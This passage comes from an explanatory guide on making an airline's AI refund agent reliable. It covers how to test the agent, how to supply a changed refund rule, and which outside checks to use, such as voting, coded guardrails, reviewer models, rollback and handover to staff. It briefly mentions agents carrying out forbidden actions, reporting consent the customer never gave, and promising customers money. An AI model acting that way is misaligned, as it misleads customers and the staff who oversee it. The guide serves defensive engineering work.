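where *τ*² measures how much the cases differ in difficulty and *q* is the average random variation between runs of one case. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the true standard error was about 7 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which looks almost three times as precise as it should.

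The airline can use the formula to divide a fixed budget. The margins below are for 95% confidence and assume, as in the same example, that success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| How the airline spends 1,000 runs | Margin on average accuracy | What it learns about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, 50 runs each | ±13 points | A lot, about very few cases |
| 200 cases, 5 runs each | ±5 points | A fair average, and which cases are unstable |
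| 1,000 cases, 1 run each | ±3 points | Nothing |

The middle row is a sensible default, and it fits the 200 cases the airline already has from its paired test. On the same assumption, the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks with five runs each would have a margin of about 13 points for airline requests in general. Comparisons between the models it tested are more precise because every model attempted the same tasks, but small differences on *τ-bench* still deserve little weight.

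Five runs are too few to judge any single case. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a particular refund will succeed in all five runs 59% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, the airline needs about 30 correct runs in a row to show that the agent fails on that refund less than 10% of the time. The airline can reserve these longer series for cases that produced mixed results and those that the new 48-hour rule affects.

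Five runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is. A refund that the agent gets right exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and chance can make the split even more uneven. Such a case averages 0.2. On average, five runs raise the score by a fifth of the distance between the true score and 1, so the airline can correct an average *C* with (5*C* − 1)/4. The four refund cases at the start would drop from 0.52 to 0.40. The Princeton researchers didn't make this correction because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. Their figures are fair for comparing models that all had five runs, but not for comparing those models with the airline's own scores from 10 or 20 runs.

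Comparing two versions of an agent can take more runs than measuring one. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a typical comparison needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. With only 200 cases, scores vary more from run to run, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 22 runs of each version. Comparing the versions case by case, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does, can somewhat reduce the number of runs the airline needs, and it also shows which cases got worse.

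For discrimination, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. An agent with 98% accuracy produces about 20 failures in 1,000 runs. With so few failures, an agent whose confidence is unrelated to its success could score anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63 by luck, and the range is wider if most of the failures come from a few cases. The airline should therefore add difficult cases until it has at least 100 failures, which narrows the range to roughly 0.44 to 0.56. It should use these extra cases only to study the agent's confidence, since they would make its accuracy look worse than it is on ordinary requests.

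Testing the effect of rephrasing requires a separate set of runs. The airline can take the same 200 cases and write five new wordings of each, based on how its customers write ("cancel pls, plans changed, want my $ back"). It should compare accuracy on these with the average of the five original runs, because a single original run may have scored high by luck. If accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, the agent is failing some customers because of how they write, and its score on neatly worded requests will overstate how well it serves customers.

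## Choosing how to give the agent new knowledge

Even if the tests show that the agent applies the 48-hour rule correctly when the rule is in its context, the airline still has to get the rule to the agent for every refund that needs it. It can put the rule in the standing instructions, have the agent look it up, package it with a procedure as a skill, train it into the model's weights, or let the agent keep notes from one customer to the next. These methods differ in who decides when the rule appears, how much else the model has to read, and how easily the airline can change the rule again.

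### Instructions the model reads every time

The harness can place the amended policy at the start of the context on every call, so the rule is there even if the agent doesn't look for it. But the model then has to process the whole policy each time. If the policy is 4,000 tokens long and a refund takes 20 calls, the model processes 80,000 tokens of policy per customer, most of it irrelevant to that customer.

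Programmers have the most experience with this method. They put a file, usually called AGENTS.md, in a project's folder, and the coding agent's harness loads it at the start of each job. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had committed such a file. Each agent attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with one written by a model.

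The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the model-written files lowered it by 2. Either change could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of file probably isn't (p = 0.038). The model-written files raised costs by 23% and the developers' files by up to 19%. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning text with the developers' files than without them. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

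The agents did follow the files. When the file mentioned a package manager called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. Most files also contained an overview of the project, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable benefit with newer models either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its attempts with no file and 56% with the file always in its context. GPT-5.5 passed 59% without the file and 57% with it. The study had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, and Khatri calculated that a study of that size would miss a true 30-point effect 43% of the time. The failed attempts are more informative, because in the near misses that Khatri examined, the agent had chosen a poor design or made a programming error, which no fact about the project would have fixed.

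Despite these results, the airline has reason to include the 48-hour rule. A coding agent can discover most of what its file contains by reading the code, but an agent can't learn from the booking system how long customers have to cancel. The file for one of Khatri's projects included a similar kind of fact, a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about a quarter sooner with the file. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to include only what the agent can't find elsewhere. For the airline, that means including the 48-hour window, the $40 charge and the cases where the charge doesn't apply, but not the rules on pets and baggage.

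Instruction files also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises builders to measure these files and maintain them like software configuration, and its author admits to running a review tool whose heading no longer gave the correct number of rules. If an airline adds a line about 48 hours but forgets to delete the line about 24, the agent has to choose between two rules. One person should be responsible for the file, and the four-item test should be rerun after each edit.

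### Looking the rule up

With retrieval, the harness splits the airline's documents into passages and searches for those that best match the current request, usually by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. It then adds the best few passages to the context. The model reads much less than it would with the entire policy in its instructions, which helps because the length of the input can by itself weaken reasoning.

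A search engine measures similarity, though, and two versions of a refund policy are almost equally similar to a question about refunds. It may return last year's page, or return the new refund window without the exception for flights that the airline cancelled. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far relevance and usefulness diverge for written procedures that agents follow. The researchers searched a library of 37,596 published procedures and had agents attempt 23 tasks with the top results, using three combinations of model and harness. In 23% of cases, a lower-ranked procedure worked better than the top-ranked one. Reordering the results by whether they covered the operations the task required raised the pass rate with the top-ranked procedure by 4 to 6 percentage points.

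Retrieval has a more basic weakness when the agent decides whether to search. A model that has learned that passengers get 24 hours has no reason to look up how long they get. It is therefore least likely to check the rules that most contradict its stored knowledge.

The harness can make the decision instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that several harnesses automatically attach a folder's instruction file when the agent opens something in that folder. The airline's harness could likewise add the current refund rules to the result of every booking look-up. The agent would then see the rules before it decided anything, but not while answering a question about pets.

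### Does new knowledge help most where the model knows least?

If so, the airline could save space by leaving out whatever the model already knows. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) make this claim in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* and add that supplying familiar knowledge can do harm. They tested three models on 50 business tasks from five industries, giving them either an ontology (a structured description of a field's terms, measures and roles), ordinary paragraphs drawn from the same material, or no added material. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.

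| Industry | Nothing added | Plain paragraphs | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The ontology column supports the claim. The two Vietnamese industries, which training data probably cover least, gained on average more than twice as much as the other three. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

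With the plain paragraphs, however, financial technology and healthcare gained 0.28 and 0.29, about as much as the Vietnamese industries. Low scores also leave more room for improvement. The paragraphs closed 64% of the gap to a perfect score in the three better-known industries and 53% in the two Vietnamese ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

The evidence of harm has the same problem. On a question about an insurance measure called the combined ratio, the model scored 0.81 with nothing added, 0.50 with the ontology, and 0.93 with plain paragraphs from the same source. On another question, about security standards for card payments, the ontology cut a perfect score to 0.42 and the paragraphs left it perfect. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that in the first case the added material displaced what the model knew, but the ontology's format or its extra length (up to 3,200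 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the paragraphs) would explain both drops better.

None of this is conclusive, because the differences between the two formats were not statistically significant for Claude on any of the four measures. In addition, the answer key came from the ontology, another copy of Claude graded the answers, and the first author developed the platform under test. The study gives good reason to supply knowledge that a model lacks, and some reason to write it in ordinary prose. It gives little reason to fear that a short, clear statement of a familiar rule will make an agent perform worse.

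### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with programs and reference material. The harness first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description. If the model selects a skill, it loads the instructions and opens the other files as needed. Fifty skills therefore add perhaps fifty lines to the context until the agent uses one. Skills suit long procedures for rare cases, such as refunding a group booking of nine passengers when two have already flown.

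The drawback is that the model may not load the skill. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) calls this choice probabilistic and warns builders not to put a requirement that must always hold in a place where it is only advice and only sometimes takes effect. The 48-hour rule applies to a large class of ordinary refunds, so it shouldn't exist only in a skill.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills helped agents on 87 tasks in fields from finance to laboratory science. Experts wrote the skills, and a program checked each result. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with skills. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted the task.

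| Agent | No skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The records of these runs suggested several causes. Some agents never opened what they had written, some diverted effort from the task to writing, and some wrote confident instructions that were wrong.

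The 16.6-point average probably overstates what an airline would gain. During the benchmark's construction, reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with skills that suited it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence for skills comes from hand-picked ones, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever its library contains. Li and colleagues also didn't control for the extra text that skills add. *SkillCenter* (2026) does, using irrelevant skills of the same length. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that scores from different editions of *SkillsBench* can't be compared because the tasks have changed.

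Long skills helped much less than shorter ones. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points and compact ones 19.0, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer, although tasks that call for more skills may be harder in other ways.

Skills can also do harm, but *SkillsBench* is weak evidence of how often. Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. With 18 combinations and three attempts each, the largest drop amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues ran the same benchmark with nine combinations, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that on 37% of tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance must account for some of those differences too. Both teams, however, saw agents struggle when the prescribed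 procedure was more complex than the task required. A skill for group refunds should therefore include a simpler alternative, such as passing the case to staff if the fare calculation fails twice.

### Can a model write the skill?

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got better results from model-written skills with a method called Ctx2Skill, described in *From Context to Skills*. It starts from a document, such as the manual for an unfamiliar system, and uses several copies of one model. One copy writes test questions about the document and criteria for marking the answers. Another answers the questions using the current skills. A judge marks the answers, and further copies study the failures and rewrite the skills to prevent them. The copy that writes the questions also improves, so the questions get harder. After five rounds of five questions each, the method retests all five versions of the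 skills on a sample of easy and hard questions and keeps the best one.

On *CL-bench*, GPT-5.1 solved 25.8% of the tasks with these skills and 21.1% without them. GPT-5.2 gained 3.2 points and reached 21.4%. Having the model write the skills in a single pass added only about one point. GPT-5.1's gain is modest, since Dou and colleagues had measured the model at 23.7% without skills. There was no comparison with human-written skills. The model still had the full document in its context, so the skills helped it read the document but didn't replace it.

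The conflict with *SkillsBench* probably arises because its agents had to write down expertise that they mostly didn't have, while Ctx2Skill extracts rules that a person had already put into a document. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) fits this explanation. A machine distilled its skills from tutorials and other material made by people, and they raised average scores from 45.0% to 56.8%.

People still seem to add something useful when they write skills themselves. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) compared hand-written skills with ones generated from recordings of people's work, using five amounts of data. The hand-written skills scored higher at three of the five, and they contained more checks and more advice on recovering from errors. The airline can have a model draft the group-refund skill from the policy and ask someone who has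 handled such refunds to add what usually goes wrong.

### Training the rule into the weights

Fine-tuning would show the model thousands of sample refunds and adjust its weights until the correct answers became likely. The model could then apply the 48-hour window without having it in context, which saves reading and avoids failed searches. But fine-tuning has three serious drawbacks for a rule like this one. Nobody can inspect the weights to check what the model has learned, each rule change requires another round of training, and a model can learn to apply the new rule everywhere, as the small transformers of Yamin and colleagues did with their altered premises.

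Training can also damage unrelated abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects other answers. A model trained heavily on refund decisions may get worse at handling lost bags, and the airline won't find out unless it repeats its tests on everything else the agent does.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on supplied answers, because it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the trained model gives it with probability *q*(*y*), the divergence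 of the new model from the old is

Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

Two equally accurate models can differ in how far training has moved them from the original model. Suppose a model counts hours correctly by one method 40% of the time, correctly by another 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding every correct answer might raise these shares in proportion, to 80% and 20%, for a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. If the sample answers all used the second method, fine-tuning on them would raise that method's share to 100%, for a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. Both trained models count correctly every time, but the one trained on sample answers has moved much further from the original, and on this theory it will have forgotten more.

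Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. A model that always applies the old 24-hour rule will never be rewarded for applying the new 48-hour rule unless the new rule is in its context during training, so the method is better suited to improving how a model uses rules than to teaching it what the rules are.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method that trains a model to keep using its stored knowledge when a retrieved document is misleading. The model answers each question with and without the document. Training reinforces successful answers of both kinds, and a further objective encourages the model to draw on its stored knowledge even when the document is present. Tuan and Sanyal cite a gain of 22.89% for the method.

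An airline should be careful about choosing a model trained like this. Resistance to misleading text would help when a clerk types 84 hours instead of 48, or a customer claims that the website promised 72. But the model might also resist the genuine amendment, because that contradicts what it learned too. The contradicting items in the four-item test would show whether it does.

### Notes, and learning after deployment

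None of these methods lets the agent learn from its own work. The simplest way to make that possible is to have the agent write notes at the end of a task and have the harness load them at the start of the next. Notes are most useful for facts that nobody has documented, such as the new meaning of the "amount" field.

A wrong note is worse than a single wrong refund because the agent repeats the mistake with every later customer. Agent B's occasional errors then become systematic, like Agent A's. Customers can also influence notes. If one insists that the window is 72 hours and the agent writes that down, the next customer may benefit.

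Adding more lessons from failures can make an agent worse even when each lesson seems reasonable. Si and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with skills from the first round of Ctx2Skill and 14.7% with skills from the fifth, because later rounds concentrated on increasingly odd questions. Choosing the best round for each document raised the score to 16.5%. An airline should likewise test a new set of notes against old cases before adopting it, and be ready to return to an earlier set.

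Some people see the lack of lasting learning as the main obstacle to dependable agents. A new employee who misapplies the refund rule on Monday usually has it right by Friday, and picks up things that no manual contains, such as which simple-looking requests tend to become complicated. An agent with fixed weights has only its notes, even after a year of handling 10,000 refunds a day, and those notes leave out anything it couldn't put into words or didn't record. The poor results of self-written skills suggest that current models aren't very good at choosing what to record.

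Other evidence suggests that different obstacles matter at least as much. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games without any change to its weights once its harness preserved its reasoning. In *SkillsBench*, agents that had an expert's procedure available still failed half the tasks, so the procedure alone was evidently not enough. Khatri's coding agents failed because their engineering was weak, which a better memory of the project would not have fixed.

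Continuous training would also make the agent harder to vouch for. The booking system accepts wrong refunds without an error, so an agent that learned from its completed cases would learn from its mistakes as if they were successes. And if its weights changed every night, last month's 1,500 trials would have tested a different version of the agent from the one now in use.

The airline doesn't need an agent that keeps learning for rules that somebody can write down. Continued learning matters more for undocumented systems, where there is little direct evidence about it. *SkillBuffBench* describes a planned comparison of agents with and without memory of earlier work, but has no published results yet. The airline can run a small version itself by comparing the agent's success on its first, tenth and hundredth refund in the altered booking system, with and without notes.

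### Choosing for the airline

Before choosing a method, the airline should run its 200 paired cases with the new material, without it, and with irrelevant text of the same length. If the agent does no better with the new material than with the irrelevant text, it isn't using the material. The set should include refunds that the new rule doesn't affect, because those are the cases the agent gets wrong when the rule is too prominent.

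Rules that contradict common practice should go where the agent can't miss them, even if that gives it more to read. For most other knowledge, the choice depends on how long it is and how often it changes.

| How often it changes | Length | Contradicts common practice? | Example | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every few months | A few lines | Strongly | The 48-hour window and $40 charge | Standing instructions, with the start date and the rule it replaces |
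| Daily or weekly | A few lines | Sometimes | Full refunds for flights to the Azores this month | A dated list that the harness attaches to each booking look-up |
| Every few months | Several pages | Slightly | Refunding a group when some have flown | A skill, with a line in the instructions on when to load it |
| Every few months | Several pages | Strongly | A fare type with its own refund rules | A skill that the harness loads whenever a booking has that fare |
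| Rarely | Many pages | Hardly | Pets and baggage | Retrieval when a customer asks |
| Without warning, and undocumented | One line | Often | The changed "amount" field | A note that a person confirms, then the instructions |
| Almost never | Too varied to write down | Hardly | Recognising what a badly worded request means | Training, if the other methods fall short, followed by a full retest |

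## Adding checks around the agent

No matter how the airline supplies the 48-hour rule, its agent will sometimes get a refund wrong, and the booking system will accept the mistake. A check outside the model can still stop the refund before it reaches the customer. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and a check stops nine in ten of those, only 0.2% of all refunds will be wrong and still reach customers, which meets the airline's target without any change to the model.

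### Voting on one small step at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to make over a million dependent moves without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

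The harness asked for one move per call. It gave the model only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so there was no long record and there were no earlier mistakes to build on. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

For each move, the harness kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its wrong votes go to the same answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then about

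((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*

At 99% accuracy the fraction in brackets is 1/99, and each extra vote of lead makes an error 99 times rarer.

| Lead required | Votes per step, on average | Error per step | Chance of finishing a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

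Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds a third to the cost and makes success nearly certain. The method works only if the steps are small. If a model makes 1,000 moves in one answer and has a 99% chance of getting each move right, it gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so there would be hardly any correct answers to vote for.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With these filters and a lead of three, the system solved the whole puzzle.

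The puzzle suits the method unusually well, because its steps are all alike and the prompt supplied the strategy. A refund has fewer steps, but some of them can't be repeated. The airline's harness can run the model five times to check whether a booking is inside the refund window, but it can't ask the customer for consent five times or send five cancellations. It would have to collect votes on the proposed action and send only the action with the most votes.

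### When every vote goes to the same wrong answer

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong vote doesn't make the next one more likely. It also assumes that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Meyerson and colleagues tested the first assumption by running 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step needed 18 votes. In the sample answers they published for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

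A knowledge conflict breaks the second condition. If the model learned the old refund rule strongly enough in training, it will choose that rule every time, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. A weaker preference also does harm. If the model picks the old rule 60% of the time on each refund that the new rule affects, voting with a required lead of three votes selects the old rule 77% of the time, and a required lead of ten selects it 98% of the time.

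Now suppose that the new rule affects 500 of the airline's 10,000 daily requests, and that the model is right 99% of the time on the others. Without voting, it makes 95 mistakes on ordinary requests and 300 on affected ones. Voting with a required lead of three removes nearly all the mistakes on ordinary requests but raises those on affected requests to about 386. The airline pays for at least three times as many answers, yet total daily mistakes fall only from 395 to about 386. If the airline had put the agent's average accuracy of 96% into the formula, it would have expected less than one mistake a day.

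### How often models make the same mistake

Repeated answers from one model are far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. If *N* answers have correlation *ρ*, their votes vary as much as those of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. Fifteen answers are therefore worth 1.8 independent ones at the lower figure and barely more than one at the higher. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain. It doesn't predict how often the majority is right, which depends on how many questions have a wrong answer as the model's favourite.

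Comparing a model's answers to the same question can miss errors that it repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, both from 2024, each question 15 times. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many that recurred in all 15. A standard method that treats disagreement between answers as a warning sign did no better than chance at finding the repeated errors. Agreement still has some value on other questions. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, a study of GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report discrimination scores for agreement between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

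Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 older models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. On one set of 400 pairs, the three averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote scored 93.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set, about safety, the vote scored 68%, below the judges' average of 71%. In *Do Large Language Models Know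 Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

That last figure is the most any vote could achieve, since a vote can't produce an answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on about 5% of open-ended mathematics questions.

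Some evidence points the other way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning, as long as their errors differ. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made every time. That is a strict test, because it didn't count errors that Llama made in only some of its answers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, but a vote that included the small models was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

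None of these experiments involved a rule that had just changed. Models from different companies have probably all learned the 24-hour window from similar public text, so their errors are likely to coincide more on that rule than elsewhere. The airline can test this by giving two models the same 60 contradicting items and counting how often both refuse the refund.

### Rules in ordinary software

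A short program can apply the 48-hour rule without interference from stored knowledge. The harness intercepts each cancellation before it reaches the booking system, reads the booking time, fare and number of passengers from the database, and calculates the refund. If the agent proposes $0 or $420 instead of $340, the harness rejects the request and leaves the booking unchanged. The agent still has to talk to the customer and work out what she wants, but it no longer decides the refund amount.

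*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on *τ²-Bench* with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the rules and none with them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the harness only refused an action, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason. The smaller drop could be due to chance. An airline's error messages should therefore tell the agent which condition failed.

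The program adds almost no delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median of 0.72 milliseconds on the airline tasks with 32 agents working at once. Writing and maintaining the rules takes much more work than running the program. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for three businesses, and people had to correct the drafts that a model produced. The airline must also update the program on the day the policy changes, or the program will keep enforcing the old window.

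Software checks catch only breaches of the rules someone has coded. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge still found breaches of the full policy in 6.5% of guarded runs, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. Many conditions are also hard to express in code. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For example, a rule that checks only the proposed action can't confirm that the customer agreed to it.

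The airline can make some of these conditions checkable by code. Sankar and colleagues' harness keeps its own record of look-ups and takes the customer's consent from a trusted screen, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by reporting that she agreed. Code still can't determine whether her insurance covers her reason for cancelling.

### A second model as reviewer

Kang and colleagues placed a reviewer, another copy of the agent's own model, between the agent and the booking system. Before each change to a booking, the reviewer received the policy, the conversation and a list of requirements. It marked each requirement as met or not, then either approved the change or told the agent what was missing. The table shows how many of 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

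| Agent | No check | Rules that see only the action | Reviewer that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The software rules blocked legitimate changes, which made Claude and Gemini perform worse. GPT-5.4 reached only 50% when it reviewed its own actions with the same list, so a separate reviewer seems to help more than a reminder to check. However, Claude's gain from the reviewer was only three tasks out of 50.

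Most of the improvement came from refusals. With the reviewer, all three agents refused every time on all 24 tasks that required a refusal. A reviewer can stop a wrong refund, but the agent still has to find the right one. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4 reliably completed five with the reviewer and five without it.

Each review requires an extra model call, and on tasks that required a change, the reviewer added between 1.7 and 3.8 conversation turns. Using GPT-5.4 mini as a cheaper reviewer reduced the cost of a run by about 13% but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 58% to 52%. The reviewer checked only what the agent did, not what it said, so an agent could still promise a customer money.

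These results are weak evidence about last Friday's change, because the policy in *τ²-Bench* contains the familiar 24-hour window, so the reviewer never had to enforce a rule that contradicted its stored knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake itself. Before the airline's reviewer gives a verdict, the airline should have it copy out the current window and count the hours. The airline should also test the reviewer on refunds that follow the old rule.

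### Comparing the result with outside records

A correct decision can still have the wrong effect. When the "amount" field changes meaning, the agent enters 340, as the policy requires, and the customer gets $80. Voting or a reviewer is unlikely to catch this, since the request looks right. The harness can catch the error by checking the preview before it sends the request, or by comparing the payment company's record with the refund the agent intended.

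This requires an extra look-up for each refund and sometimes a wait. It misses every case in which the agent requests the wrong action and the request succeeds, such as a refusal under the old rule.

The outside records can also be wrong or unavailable. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for made-up citations, compared two ways of using the same databases. Flagging a citation when any one database lacked it raised a false alarm on 73% of genuine citations. Flagging it only when every database lacked it cut false alarms to 5% but let more fakes through. Some false alarms occurred because a database didn't respond and the checker counted that as "no record". The airline's harness should treat a failed look-up as unknown and try again, never as proof that the refund didn't happen.

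### Going back to a checkpoint

Once a check finds a mistake, the harness needs a way to undo it. Suppose the agent is refunding a school party of nine travellers and uses the wrong fare for the sixth. If the harness saved the agent's record and the state of the bookings after each traveller, it can restore both to how they were after the fifth.

A rollback has to restore the agent's record and its environment together. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, agents did worse when the record looked corrected but the grid still held the wrong value. The rollback should also add a note about what went wrong, because an agent that restarts from the same context may well repeat the error.

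The harness can only roll back mistakes that a check has found, and it can't recall money that has reached a customer's card. Holding each refund for an hour before release leaves time to correct it, but slows the service. The harness must also keep a list of completed payments that a rollback doesn't erase, or the agent may refund the fifth traveller twice. Sankar and colleagues guard against a similar error by recording each one-time action before sending it, so that the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown.

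### Handing doubtful cases to staff

A person can handle the cases in which the agent is least confident. Suppose an airline's agent would get 1,000 of 10,000 requests wrong, and the airline sends the 1,500 requests with the lowest confidence to staff. If those include 600 of the failures (60%), staff can correct those 600. The agent still gets the other 400 wrong among the 8,500 requests it handles alone, so its failure rate on those is 4.7% instead of 10%.

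This result requires a discrimination of about 0.75. If the agent's confidence predicted failure no better than chance, the 1,500 would contain only 150 failures, and 10% of the rest would still go wrong. For the rest to meet the airline's target of 99.8%, the 1,500 would have to include 983 of the 1,000 failures.

At the airline's earlier prices, staff cost $5 more per request than the agent, and an ordinary failure costs $100. Handing over 1,500 requests therefore costs an extra $7,500 and prevents up to $60,000 of damage. Handing over a request saves money on average if the agent has more than a 5% chance of failing, provided that staff have time for the request and handle it correctly. Staff need the amended policy too, since they have spent years applying the 24-hour rule.

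Confidence is a poor guide to errors that the model makes every time. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 failures are confident uses of the old rule, all among the 500 requests that the new rule affects. Handing over cases the agent is unsure about would catch none of these 300. The agent's failure rate on its own requests would still be 4.7%, but it would fail 60% of the customers the change was meant to help. If the airline also sent those 500 requests to staff until the agent had passed its tests on them, the agent would fail on only 100 of its remaining 8,000 requests, or 1.25%.

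Some companies already send certain types of cases to people. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Lyft does this for sensitive issues involving fraud or safety, but doesn't prescribe every step its agents take on other issues, because rigid scripts fail in situations nobody foresaw.

### Matching checks to mistakes

For the airline, the choice of checks depends on which mistakes it expects. The entries below are judgements based on how each check works.

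| Mistake | Voting | Software rule | Outside records | Reviewing model | Handover on low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the hours once | Usually catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Usually catches it | Often catches it |
| Uses the old 24-hour window | Misses it | Catches it, if up to date | Misses it | Uncertain | Usually misses it |
| Misunderstands the "amount" field | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
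| Cancels without the customer's agreement | Unreliable | Catches it, if she agrees on a screen | Misses it | Usually catches it | Unreliable |
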